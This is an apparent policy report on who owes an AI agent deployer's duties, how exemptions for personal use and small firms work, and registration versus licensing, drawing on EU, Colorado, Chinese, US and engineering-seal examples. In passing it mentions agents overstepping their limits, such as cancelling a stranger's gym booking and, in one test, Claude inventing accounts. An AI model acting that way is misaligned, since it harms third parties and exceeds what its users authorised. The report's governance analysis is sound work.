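A law can assign the deployer's duties to whoever sets the agent's permissions, whoever benefits from its work, all the parties jointly, or a default deployer that the law names. Two ordinary cases show how these choices differ. In one, a company supplies every part of an agent that shops and books appointments for a consumer, who pays a monthly fee. In the other, a clerk connects a personal agent to an employer's email and payment systems without telling anyone.

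| Rule | Consumer subscription agent | Agent an employee installed without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets permissions | Both: the company chooses the agent's abilities, and the customer chooses which accounts to connect | The employee, unless the rule also counts the access the employer gave the employee |
| Whoever benefits | The customer, whom a personal-use exemption may release, and arguably the company through its fees | Usually the employer, which gets the work |
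| Joint liability with contractual recourse | The victim can claim from either, and the company's terms decide who bears the cost in the end | The victim can claim from either, but the employer will recover little from the employee |
| Named default deployer | The company | The employer, if the agent acts through its accounts |

The permissions test follows control most closely. It also covers a vendor that tries to avoid responsibility by pointing to its customers' choices. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against it. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the judge's reasoning was that Comet had the user's permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to an appeal court. The test should also cover whoever leaves old permissions in place, since the procurement agent in the security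 agencies' scenario became dangerous because nobody had reviewed its access after the first day.

Under a permissions rule, and perhaps under the EU definition as well, a clerk who uses a private agent for work could personally owe a deployer's duties without the budget or authority to carry them out. The benefit test avoids that result and gives employers a reason to find out what agents their staff have installed. But it is poor at identifying who can prevent harm, because several parties benefit from almost every agent, and the one that gains most may be unable to change anything about it.

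Joint and several liability protects the victim better than either test. Suppose an agent causes €60,000 of damage, and a court finds the small firm that configured it 50% at fault, the volunteer who wrote its scaffold 20% and the model's developer 30%. The firm has only €5,000 and the volunteer has nothing. If each party pays only its own share, the victim gets €23,000, made up of €5,000 from the firm and €18,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full €60,000 from the developer. The developer can then recover only €5,000 from the firm and nothing from the volunteer, so it bears about 92% of the loss despite being 30% at fault.

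Developers would probably respond to joint liability by raising prices or refusing small customers. Colorado's act instead divides liability between deployers and developers according to their relative fault, and creates no new joint and several liability. It also makes a developer liable only where the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. Joint liability also leaves open who must keep the logs or respond to inspectors, since it determines only who pays.

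A default rule settles which party is responsible before anything goes wrong. Srinivasan suggests a similar rule for chains of agents, under which the developer of the coordinating agent would be presumed to bear primary responsibility unless it could rebut the presumption. For deployers' duties, a workable default would name the company that sells a finished agent to consumers and, in the workplace, the organisation whose accounts the agent uses. Responsibility could pass to another party only if that party had agreed to it in writing and could actually change the agent's permissions and stop it. An employer should be able to escape responsibility for an agent that a clerk runs secretly by showing that it had tried to block such software. A written ban alone should not be enough, because employers would then adopt one and make no effort to find such agents.

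The default does not resolve the case of Andrew, who assembled his agent himself, because responsibility would fall on him or, if he is exempt, on nobody. It also does nothing about deployers who hide. For finished products and workplaces, however, it gives the inspector and the victim a party to start with. Joint liability can then be reserved for parties that will not disclose who configured the agent.

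### When contracts move the duty

A badly drawn rule will probably fail first in contracts. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability, cap damages, shift compliance to the deployer and make human oversight a condition of the agreement. Such terms do not bind regulators or consumers, but they can leave a small customer to bear the full cost. An inspector should be suspicious of a contract that obliges the customer to review every action when the vendor ships the product with approvals switched off.

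Colorado's act voids contract clauses that shift liability for one party's own discriminatory acts to the other party, but it does not void such clauses for ordinary losses, such as a misdirected payment. The protection also has an exception for cases where the developer has met its documentation duties and the deployer used the product in an unintended way. Vendors therefore benefit from listing many excluded uses, as they do under the EU's rule on cooperation between providers. A regulator should compare the exclusions with the sales material, and be concerned if most of the incidents it sees involve "unintended" uses.

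A regulator can also test whether the named deployer has any control. Suppose it visits 50 deployers and asks each to lower its agent's spending limit and disconnect one account that afternoon. If 40 have to ask the vendor to make these changes, the rule has put the duty on the wrong party.

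## Setting exemptions for personal use and small businesses

The deployer a law identifies will often be a freelancer, a shop with two employees or a person at home with a free scaffold. Legislatures usually exempt some of these people from duties that bind larger deployers, most often because of the cost of complying. Writing a risk policy takes about as long for one agent as for a hundred, so it is a greater burden for a firm with little revenue.

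Inspecting home users' agents also raises a privacy problem. To find out what a hobbyist's agent did, an inspector has to read its logs, which may include the family's emails, bank balance and medical appointments. Few legislatures would want officials to read all that to investigate a minor task such as a restaurant booking.

Inspectors are also scarce. When Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law this year, the General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the new act, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 830 hours a year. If one inquiry takes 20 hours (an invented figure), the extra post could cover about 40 deployers a year statewide.

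All these reasons depend on small deployers doing little damage. That used to be roughly true, because a business needed staff to reach many people. If each salesperson phones 60 people a day, a firm needs almost 1,700 salespeople to reach 100,000 people in a day. One person running 500 agents can reach as many if each agent messages 200 people. An exemption based on staff numbers would cover this person.

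### Purely personal use

The EU's AI Act excludes private users in two places. Article 2(10) exempts deployers from their obligations if they are natural persons engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Article 3(4) excludes use in a "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer, without the word "purely". The difference could matter to a translator whose agent sorts family and client emails together. The translator does not meet the test in Article 2(10), but could argue from Article 3(4) that sorting the family emails is exempt.

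Under either article, it makes no difference whom the activity affects. Suppose a parent has an agent rank 30 applicants for a job as a nanny. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose, so a company using the same agent to hire staff would owe the Article 26 duties once they apply. On a plain reading the parent owes none of them, although the 29 unsuccessful applicants are no better off than if a company had rejected them.

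The exclusion also leaves home users exposed because it lifts only the obligations of deployers. A parent who assembled this agent at home may also be its provider, since the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier obligations than deployers. An authority seems very unlikely to pursue the parent, but a drafter who copies the EU wording should extend the exclusion to people who build an agent for themselves.

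EU courts have been interpreting a similar phrase in data protection law for longer. That law exempts a "purely personal or household activity". Bodil Lindqvist, who taught religious classes in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home that described 18 of her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only private and family life, so it did not cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read.

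František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his roof after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption did not apply, because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. He could still have a lawful reason to film, because the Court allowed the Czech courts to weigh his interest in protecting his home.

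By that logic, an agent that logs in to a stranger's booking system would also fall outside a household exemption. The Court may not read the AI Act the same way, because "non-professional" describes the capacity in which the user acts, not where the effects fall, and Ryneš was not acting professionally when he filmed the footpath. A legislature that wants to apply the approach in his case to agents should therefore expressly exempt only private agents that act solely on the user's own files and accounts.

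### Relief for small firms in the EU and Colorado

Article 26 has no exception for small deployers. The AI Act helps small firms in other ways, for instance by giving them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI systems under an authority's supervision. It also sets a lower cap on their fines. Breaching Article 26 can cost a large firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €1.5 million risks a fine of at most €45,000.

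Colorado's 2024 act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the requirements for a risk-management programme, impact assessments and a public statement about their systems (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). They still had to tell people that they were using AI to make decisions about them, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal. They also had 90 days to notify the attorney general if they found that their system had discriminated.

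The exemption in effect let a small firm rely on the developer's work, provided that it met several conditions for as long as it ran the system. The firm could not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning had to come from other sources. It could use the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed. It also had to show consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

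Those conditions suit a scoring tool that a firm buys and uses unchanged, but they fit agents badly. An agent that keeps notes on past jobs arguably learns from the firm's own data, and a firm that connects one more tool to its agent may have gone beyond the disclosed uses. The headcount limit also gives employers a reason to automate, because an employer with 55 staff that replaces six of them with agents drops to 49 and becomes eligible.

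The 2024 act never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, has no threshold for staff or revenue, but small firms still avoid the three duties from which the 2024 act would have exempted them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law no longer requires risk programmes, impact assessments or public statements from any deployer. Small firms do gain a duty to keep compliance records for three years.

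Size still matters for one right, which lets people who receive an adverse decision ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lists seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the deployer's "size and capacity", the magnitude of the harm and whether it is reversible. The deployer must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies somebody a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. A small firm would then have to show that it could not carry out the review, technically or financially, or that the review could not change the result.

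The draft also calls for a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this will be difficult for small firms with few staff. It may be impossible in a two-person firm, but the draft calls for it only "whenever feasible", which answers most of the objection.

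A flexible standard like this gives firms no fixed number to stay under, but a shop owner cannot be sure in advance what the law requires. The attorney general has tried to reassure businesses by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) points out in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). A small employer that sent no explanation to 30 rejected applicants could face $600,000 if each omission counted separately. Until 2030, the act allows 60 days to correct violations, unless they were knowing or repeated.

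### Choosing what to measure

Legislatures disagree even about the conventional measures of business size. One unsuccessful bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees and those with less than $5 million in annual revenue. Meeting either test was apparently enough, so a ten-person trading firm with $200 million in revenue would have been exempt.

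California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's act both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the two states have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law. That law can cover a business because its revenue exceeds about $26.6 million or because of how much personal information it trades. The second test can bring in a tiny firm with a large database that a headcount test would exempt.

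A drafter setting exemptions for agents has more measures to choose from. Suppose a two-person firm with revenue of €1.5 million chases unpaid bills for shops. It runs 500 agents, each of which messages 200 debtors a day and can grant up to €50 a day in discounts. A furniture maker with 300 employees and revenue of €60 million runs three agents. One pays suppliers up to €40,000 a day, and the others answer staff questions about holidays and draft internal reports. Together they take 600 actions a day. The firms, their figures and the limits in the table are invented for illustration.

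| Yardstick and limit | Two people, 500 agents | 300 people, three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount: 50 employees | Exempt | Bound |
| Revenue: €5 million | Exempt | Bound |
| Number of agents: 50 | Bound | Exempt |
| Number of actions: 10,000 a day | Bound (100,000) | Exempt (600) |
| Spending power: €30,000 a day | Exempt (€25,000) | Bound (€40,000) |
| Type of action: contacting or paying outsiders | Bound for all 500 agents | Bound for the payment agent |
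| Harm to third parties: 1,000 outsiders affected before the next daily check | Bound (100,000) | Exempt (a few suppliers) |

An inspector can check headcount and revenue against records that firms already keep for tax. In this case, though, an exemption based on either measure would cover the firm that contacts 100,000 strangers a day but not the one that mostly risks its own money.

Counting agents instead would be difficult because it is unclear what counts as one agent. The debt firm could describe its software as 500 agents or as one agent handling 500 files at once, and some agents start temporary copies of themselves for parts of a task. Counting actions avoids that problem but would give reading a web page the same weight as threatening a debtor with court. A sensible count would include only actions that change something outside the deployer's own systems.

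An agent's spending limit is unusually easy to verify because a bank or card issuer can enforce and report it. But the limit mainly measures what the deployer itself could lose. In the Melbourne gym case, for example, the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without spending anything.

Expected harm to third parties is the criterion closest to the law's purpose, but deployers would have to estimate it in advance and would have a reason to guess low. The type of action is a workable substitute because drafters can list the actions likely to hurt outsiders, such as contacting them, taking or sending their money, or changing their records. Such a list would also cover a hobbyist whose agent sends one email, so it needs a second criterion to keep the duties in proportion.

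The type of action an agent takes could decide whether its operator has any duties, and the number of such actions could decide how many. If an agent takes fewer than 100 listed actions a day without approval, its operator might only have to keep a log and a working off switch, while the operator of a busier agent would have all the duties. A business's size could then affect its fines, as it does in the EU, but not whether it is covered.

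### Splitting, bunching and disguised business use

Any fixed limit gives deployers a reason to restructure to stay under it. If duties begin at 50 agents, the debt firm can divide its 500 among 11 companies with no more than 49 each. It only has to register the companies and copy its software, whereas an employer splitting up 300 staff to get under a limit of 50 would need at least seven companies and would have to move people's contracts.

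The usual remedy is to add connected companies together. The EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized firm counts the staff of linked enterprises, such as a parent and the subsidiaries it controls. For agents, the rule should cover more than ownership, because friends or relatives can hold the shares. Companies whose agents share a payment account, a configuration or a person who can switch them all off should count as one deployer.

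Bunching, in which firms stay just below a limit, is harder to prevent because it is legal. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied it in France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. In data from 1995 to 2007, they found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms above the limit as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms that reported 49 employees may have had more, so part of the effect may be misreporting.

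Agents would probably bunch more than employees do. A French firm that stops hiring at 49 gives up the work of a fiftieth person, but a deployer can give its forty-ninth agent twice as many tasks at little cost. The size of the jump at the limit also matters. If duties cost €6,000 a year and all begin with the fiftieth agent, that agent costs €6,000. If the fiftieth agent brings only its own share of the duties, at €120, few deployers will bother to avoid it. (Both figures are illustrations.)

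The French researchers could see the bunching because firms on both sides of the limit filed the same records. If deployers below the limit report nothing, a regulator cannot tell whether 20 firms or 2,000 are just below it. The regulator could instead ask the larger model developers and hosting companies how many customers they have in each band of activity, without names. A cluster just below the limit would be a reason to change the rule.

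Other deployers will claim that their business use is personal. Someone who resells concert tickets every weekend may run the agent from a home computer on a consumer subscription and sincerely call it a hobby. Colorado's act has no separate exclusion for personal use, but it binds only people doing business in the state, so it is arguable whether it covers a homeowner who lets an agent choose between applicants for a spare flat.

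EU consumer law has dealt with mixed purposes before. In *Gruber* (2005), a farmer had bought roof tiles for a building that was part home and part farm. The Court of Justice held that a buyer with mixed purposes can use the special rules on where consumers may sue only if the business share is negligible. Under a similar test, the duties would apply to the ticket reseller and the translator with one inbox. To make the test enforceable, a law could presume business use when an agent earns money or regularly deals with strangers, and let the user prove otherwise.

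### A hobbyist whose agent harms a stranger

Even an honest hobbyist can cause harm. A common proposal is to exempt hobbyists from duties that apply before any harm occurs but keep them liable for harm they cause. The AI Act already works roughly this way, because Article 2(10) lifts only the Act's own obligations and leaves national compensation law unchanged. This approach keeps inspectors out of people's homes while still giving hobbyists a reason to be careful. Prior duties would achieve little, since an authority that handles 40 inquiries a year will hardly ever check a hobbyist.

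The case against exempting hobbyists is that an agent can do the same damage whoever owns it, and that liability works well only for medium-sized harms. People don't sue over small harms, such as losing a place in a gym class. When the harm is large, the hobbyist may be judgment-proof (too poor to pay what a court could order). The victim may also be unable to prove anything, because the exemption released the hobbyist from keeping the log that would have shown what happened.

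A law can meet the last objection with a fairly light burden on users. It can let hobbyists choose not to keep logs but provide that, if an agent harms a stranger and no log exists, the court will presume that the user authorised the harmful step. Scaffolds can write logs automatically, so most users would only have to leave the setting on. Nobody would inspect the logs unless a stranger made a claim.

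The other two objections justify some prior duties, but only for a small group of hobbyists. An agent that sorts its owner's photographs can stay fully exempt. If an agent can contact strangers or change their records without asking, its owner should have to limit how often it does so and keep approval switched on for any action it cannot undo. Under the EU's current wording, an owner who lets an agent do these things purely for fun has neither duty.

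## Choosing between registration and a licence

A law's exemptions determine which deployers it doesn't cover, but the authority still has to identify the rest. It can require them to register or to obtain a licence. Neither approach has been properly tested on AI agents. The closest test on private individuals is the registration of hobby drones in the United States.

### What each instrument gives a regulator

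Registration tells the regulator whom to contact. Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular add-on tool for agents sends bank details to a thief. If the register records which scaffold each deployer uses, the regulator can write the same day to everyone who might have installed the tool. Registration also creates an offence that is easy to prove. An inspector who cannot show that a firm supervised its agent badly can still show that the firm is not on the register. But a reckless deployer can meet the registration duty by filling in the form correctly.

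A licence lets the regulator refuse a deployer, attach conditions, or withdraw permission later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses companies that run driverless cars. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. With only a register, the department would have known whom to contact but would have had no permit to suspend.

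Using that power takes a lot of staff time. If a state has 20,000 deployers and officials spend ten hours on each application, they need 200,000 hours, or about 96 full-time posts (the figures in this example are invented). A register can run on an automatic form, and checking 1% of the entries at 20 hours each takes about two posts. An office staffed as thinly as Colorado's would probably approve licence applications without reading them, which would make the licence an expensive form of registration. A refusal rate near zero, with no withdrawals, strongly suggests that this has happened.

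Under both schemes, the regulator also has to find deployers who have not registered or obtained a licence. From outside, an unregistered agent looks like any other unless registered agents have to show a number and somebody asks for it. Under a licence, the regulator must also check whether the deployer keeps to its conditions. An inspector has to visit to check a condition such as "adequate supervision", but can check a €1,000 ceiling on the agent's payment card by writing to the bank. Ceilings also last longer than a licence for one particular configuration, which would soon be out of date because a deployer can reconfigure an agent in an afternoon.

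The drafter must also choose what goes on the register. Listing each agent brings back the problem of whether 500 copies of an agent count as 500 agents or one. It is simpler to register the deployer once and have every agent it runs show the deployer's number.

### The EU database

Few deployers have to register under Article 49 of the EU's AI Act. Before a high-risk system of the kind listed in Annex III goes on the market or into use, its provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Deployers must register only if they are public authorities or EU institutions, or act on behalf of either. They find the system in the database and record that they use it, along with their contact details and a summary of their assessment of its effects on people's rights.

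Article 26 forbids the public body to use an unregistered system and requires the body to inform the supplier. Enforcement therefore takes little work from regulators, because every public buyer checks that its supplier has registered. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and biometrics go into a closed section, and systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems.

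A town that uses an agent to assess benefit claims will therefore be in the database. If a bank uses one to refuse loans, only its supplier will be listed, so a rejected borrower can look up the product but not the lenders that use it. The invoice agent will not be listed because it is not high-risk.

### China's policy on agents

China has gone further, at least in written policy. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration (its internet regulator), the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

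The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent does by itself and to overrule it. The Opinions do not assign particular decisions to these classes. For the invoice agent, a drafter might let only the user change a supplier's bank details, require authorisation for payments above €1,000, and let the agent match invoices to orders on its own.

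For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are permissible and apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. Because they can exclude a use, the scheme is close to a licence, although filing alone would resemble registration. Geopolitechs expects this regime to cover finance, medicine, the courts and government services. Entertainment and office work are regulated more lightly, through self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. An agent that only pays a firm's own invoices would presumably count as office work.

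The Opinions also propose to "explore" registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and make them searchable. The platforms would list each agent's declared capabilities, its developer, how it is deployed and its compliance certificates. They would work more like a business directory than a police register. Firms would have a reason to join if other people's agents refused to deal with agents they could not look up.

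Commentators disagree about whether any of the document is binding. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) calls it "rules", while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines. Xinhua's description fits the text better, because most of the instructions are to study, explore, encourage and support, and one item calls for officials to speed up research into the policies and regulations that agents need. The item on sensitive sectors provides for filing "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so any duty to file must come from one of those. The chapter on safety and governance sets no fines or deadlines.

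The regulator's account fits this reading. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes the Opinions as a way to carry out the "AI+" policy of August 2025. That policy aims for above 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027, and a government with that target has little reason to license every user.

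The start date of the Opinions has also caused confusion. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups them with rules on human-like AI services as developments of July 2026, but a start date of 15 July probably belongs to the rules on human-like services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* records adoption of the Opinions on 8 May and gives no date of entry into force.

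China has so far relied on advice for people who run open-source agents themselves. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes a draft guide for individuals and organisations on installing, configuring, using and removing such agents. The guide also covers "shadow agents" that employees install without approval, but not commercial products.

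### Two American bills

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would leave much of the checking to private organisations. One is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, to write standards to help organisations know which agents are running on their own networks. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and runs each one, and be able to cut off its access at any time.

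The bill would create no public register, so an inspector would have to ask each organisation for its list. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports, although federal contractors would face pressure to meet them. The standards would give a firm a useful method for finding out about the clerk's secret agent, but a firm that prefers not to know could ignore them.

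Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act uses the word registration, but it is closer to a licence. Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. It would give consumers the right to send an agent to large online platforms in their place. The company behind the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and certify that it meets certain duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). These include following the user's instructions, keeping records and not using the data for advertising.

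The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, shows how the vetting would work. It covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The FTC could let companies register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or a recognised certification body would then evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC could remove a company from the register for breaking its duties, and platforms could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says the aim is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the quiz app that supplied user data to Cambridge Analytica.

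The draft does not make clear whether an agent could start work on the company's own attestation or only after the evaluation. A company could survive a six-month wait, but the same wait would amount to a ban for somebody who built an agent over a weekend. The draft covers that person because its definition of a provider includes users who run an agent only for themselves, although the bill is designed around companies that supply agents to others, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

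Some agents can also bypass the registry. The bill has agents enter a platform through a separate interface, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and visits the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet, for example, logged in to Amazon with its customers' accounts. If a platform cannot tell such an agent from a person, only the companies that choose to use the separate interface will register.

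Neither bill is law, and no jurisdiction appears to license people or firms simply for running a general-purpose agent. Some existing licences do cover particular uses of agents. A firm that needs a licence to manage other people's investments needs it whether a person or an agent picks the shares. Similarly, the rules on licensed engineers apply whatever software they use to design a bridge. A legislature could add conditions on agents to licences like these without creating a new licensing office, because the regulator already knows who holds the licences and can withdraw them.

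### Drone registration in the United States

In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule that required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. Owners had to give their names, physical addresses and email addresses, and display a unique number on the aircraft (*Taylor v. Huerta*, D.C. Cir. 2017). Registration was free for the first 30 days and cost $5 per person after that, according to the FAA (2022). Owners who did not register faced fines and up to three years in prison.

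John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the FAA's registration rule for model aircraft in court and won. In 2012 Congress had forbidden the FAA to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and the court held in May 2017 that the rule violated that ban. The judges accepted that registration might improve safety somewhat, but said that only Congress could lift the ban. Congress restored the requirement in a defence bill in December 2017. A legislature that wants hobbyists who run AI agents to register should therefore explicitly give the regulator the power to require it, and check whether an older exemption for private use, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would prevent this.

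A register alone doesn't show how many owners failed to register, so estimating that number takes a separate count. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, cites FAA estimates, based on registration data, of 1.69 million recreational and 727,000 commercial drones at the end of 2022. In its latest forecast, the FAA also uses import figures and a survey of operators.

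Agents do not pass through customs, so a regulator would need another source, such as customer numbers from hosting companies. If those companies reported 50,000 customers running unattended agents and the register held 8,000 names, about 16% would have complied. (These figures are an illustration.)

The FAA also exempts recreational drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. DJI, a leading drone maker, sells models that weigh 249 grams. Bunching therefore happens in product design as well as in company size, and makers of scaffolds could similarly design products to stay just under a limit on what an agent may do.

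Hobbyist drone pilots also have to pass a test, but an easier one than commercial drone pilots, who pay to take a supervised exam at a test centre. The hobbyists' test, the Recreational UAS (unmanned aircraft systems) Safety Test, is free and online, and candidates can correct their wrong answers until they pass. It keeps almost nobody out, but it makes pilots read the rules once. A scaffold could similarly require users to finish a ten-minute lesson before their agent can contact strangers.

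A number painted on a drone is of little use to someone watching from the ground, so the FAA's Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their location. Operators had to comply by September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024.

GAO found that the local police forces and other agencies it contacted knew little about the system. An officer who picked up a drone's identifier had to ask one of 25 FAA liaison officers for the owner's name. The liaison officers covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. They typically answered within 48 hours, while a small drone can stay in the air for perhaps half an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would significantly delay their response.

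Access has improved since. By January 2026 the FAA had built a look-up system that the Department of Homeland Security can use, although the Justice Department opted out, according to updates on GAO's website. In March 2026, more than ten years after the registration rule, FAA staff showed local and state police an application that displays the registration data of drones flying nearby. A drafter should budget for the look-up service at the same time as the register, since victims and police need the registration data while the agent is still running.

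### When registration reaches individuals

Drone registration has reached hobbyists largely because a drone is a physical object. People often buy one from a shop that can tell them the rules. The manufacturer can build in the transmitter, so most owners have nothing to install. Neighbours notice the drone overhead, and the pilot usually has to be close enough to see it, so a police officer can find them.

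An agent on a home computer has none of these features, but there are substitutes for some of them. A paid account with a model developer or a hosting company can serve as the point of sale, and the company could ask for a registration number before it lets an agent contact strangers unattended. This does not work when someone runs a freely downloaded model on their own machine.

The visible number could be a credential that the agent presents to websites, as in Warner's bill and the Chinese plan for digital identities. People would get one only if websites turned away or slowed down agents without it. To do that, websites would have to detect agents that pose as people.

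Registration also adds little where the agent acts through its owner's account. Andrew's agent in Melbourne presumably used his own gym membership, so the booking company could already find him. Registration would help more where an agent emails people who have never heard of its owner, or invents accounts, as Claude did in the British test. But few people who let an agent invent accounts would have put their own names on a register. The robocall rules avoid this problem by requiring phone companies, rather than each caller, to register.

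If hobbyists had a general duty to register, mostly careful people would comply. It makes more sense to ask individuals for a registration number only where a company or website will check it, and to require registration of businesses whose agents contact or pay outsiders without approval. Licences suit the smaller group of deployers whose agents could do severe and irreversible harm in one step, if there are few enough of them for officials to read every application. The deployer of an agent that controls a town's water supply would qualify.

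The regulator can test whether a register works by checking how many of the deployers involved in harmful incidents are on it. Suppose it investigates 60 incidents in a year and identifies the deployer in each. If only 12 of those deployers were registered, the register missed four out of five, however many names it holds.

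## Requiring a named person to approve the agent's work: the engineer's seal as a model

An inspector can usually find the company behind an agent from a register or a licence, but neither shows who there, if anyone, checked what the agent was doing. Requiring a named person to sign off on the agent's work fills that gap, and American engineering has long had a similar requirement in the engineer's seal. An engineer who seals a set of drawings is personally answerable for them, even if somebody else drew them, and can lose the right to practise if they are bad.

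### The licence, the seal and responsible charge

Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. The boards are members of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes model texts for states to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), nobody may practise engineering without a licence or an exemption. Applicants must pass exams and satisfy the board on education, experience and character. The licence belongs to the individual, who cannot transfer it. A firm needs a separate certificate and must name a licensed person as its managing agent.

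The seal itself is only "a symbol, image, or list of information". It matters because engineers may put it only on work of which they had "responsible charge", which the law defines as "direct control and personal supervision". NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023) break this down into four conditions, and the engineer must meet and document all of them:

- The client makes the request directly to the engineer or to somebody in the engineer's firm.
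- The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and contributes before they are complete.
- The engineer reviews the final version.
- The engineer has the authority to make any necessary changes, and makes them.

Engineers must also stay within their own field of competence. A bridge designer may not seal the wiring plan.

North Carolina's board tightened its rule on responsible charge in May 2024. Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that engineers must be able to change or reject work in progress as well as the final product. They must also be able to answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to show that they understood them. If the board doubts this, the engineer has to prove it from records. But the people doing the work no longer have to be the engineer's employees. That matters for agents because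 a deployer rarely employs the people who built one.

### Why engineers may not seal finished plans

These conditions rule out plan stamping, in which an engineer seals work they did not direct. Typically, someone without a licence draws the plans and pays an engineer to stamp them. In *Responsible Charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires involvement "from conception to completion" and says that reviewing drawings after somebody else has prepared them is not enough. Even a careful late reviewer sees the choices on the page but not the assumptions behind them, and is under pressure to pass a finished design that a client is waiting for.

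The rule can also apply to sound work. In Missouri, a developer refused to pay an architect an extra $17,000, and the architect refused to seal the plans. The developer hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, made the changes the planning commission needed and sealed every page. According to *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, nobody contended that the result was substandard, but in 2003 the board sought to discipline him. A legislature that wants to punish late approval of good work should say so expressly, because a defendant like Bird will have a sympathetic case.

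States also offer engineers honest ways to review other people's work. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Chapter 196-23* (2025), a reviewing engineer may have to write a report on the findings, and the seal then goes on that report. The same distinction between reviewing work and approving it would help with agents. A bookkeeper who reads an agent's payments from last week can sign a statement of what the check covered, but should not sign as the person who approved them.

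### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes how it happened.

The second-floor walkway hung below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, each hung separately from the same six steel rods, which ran down from the roof. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the connections between the upper rods and the fourth-floor beams, which then had to carry both walkways.

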